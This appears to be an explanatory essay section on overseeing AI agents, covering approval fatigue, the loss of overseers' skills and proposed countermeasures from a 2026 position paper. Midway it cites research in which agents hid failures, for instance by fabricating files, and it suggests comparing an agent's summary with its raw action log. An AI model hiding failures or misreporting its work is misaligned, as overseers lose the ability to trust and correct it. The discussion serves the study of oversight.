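### When the AI acts

In all these experiments, the overseer judged one output at a time. AI agents, which carry out tasks through many steps with little human direction, are harder to oversee. An agent writing software may read files, run commands, change its plan and edit code. If it takes 300 actions an hour and each needs 20 seconds to check, reviewing an hour's work takes 100 minutes, so one person cannot fully review even a single agent in real time.

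*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents also make people worse at overseeing them. Users have to approve one request after another, and many stop paying close attention, which agent developers call approval fatigue. Over time, people who leave the work to an agent lose the skills they need to spot its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when it fails.

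They also fear a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. A tired overseer may approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. Training on those approvals could favour agents that produce more of this kind of output, which would make careless approval even more likely.

They partly accept the reply that better explanations and records would solve the problem. But they object that following explanations requires the same attention that long sessions exhaust, and that explanations cannot make up for an overseer's lack of time or skill to review the work. They propose six kinds of measure instead.

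| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record your own decision before seeing the agent's; answer "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval |
| Fewer and better decisions | Let the agent do routine work unasked; review related changes together; have software check what needs no judgment |
| Monitoring of oversight | Plant known errors to see whether the overseer catches them; track whether reviews get faster while approvals stay the same |
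| Training | Regularly do the task without AI; practise telling fluent output from correct output |
| Workload | Enforced breaks, rotation and shared shifts |
| Role | Choose overseers who know the work and do not benefit from approving it |

Explanations still matter here, but their faithfulness matters more than it did for the maze. An overseer who cannot inspect 300 actions depends on the agent's summary and cannot check a step that the summary omits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures, for instance by fabricating files. They suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. Software could do much of that comparison, so it need not add to the overseer's workload.

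Their position paper has no new data, and the evidence for its claims varies in strength. The claim that agents produce more than people can review needs little support beyond arithmetic. The evidence on approval is weaker. It includes a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study shows which shortcuts people take, but not how many errors get through as a result.

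The central claim, "Oversight degrades the overseer", goes further than the evidence. Much of the research behind it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise AI. Some of the evidence is developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Loss of skill over months is plausible, but short experiments cannot detect it. The physicians' unaided accuracy stayed level through a session of 40 heart sounds, but this is weak evidence of what a year of relying on the AI would do. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential".

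Their proposals are also largely untested on agents. The case for recording a decision first draws on Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but the heart-sound study, published three months after Mitchell and colleagues' paper, weakens it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, planted errors and audits remain effective even when an overseer's judgment declines. A planted error can reveal that decline, but it does not catch the real errors the overseer misses in the meantime. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

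Planting errors in an agent's work would at least let an organisation measure how often its overseers catch them, rather than assume it. Suppose a company plants 20 errors and the developer overseeing the agent catches six. The estimated detection rate is 30%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The company would need to plant many more to tell whether a new kind of explanation had raised the rate, and it would have to stop any missed errors from taking effect.
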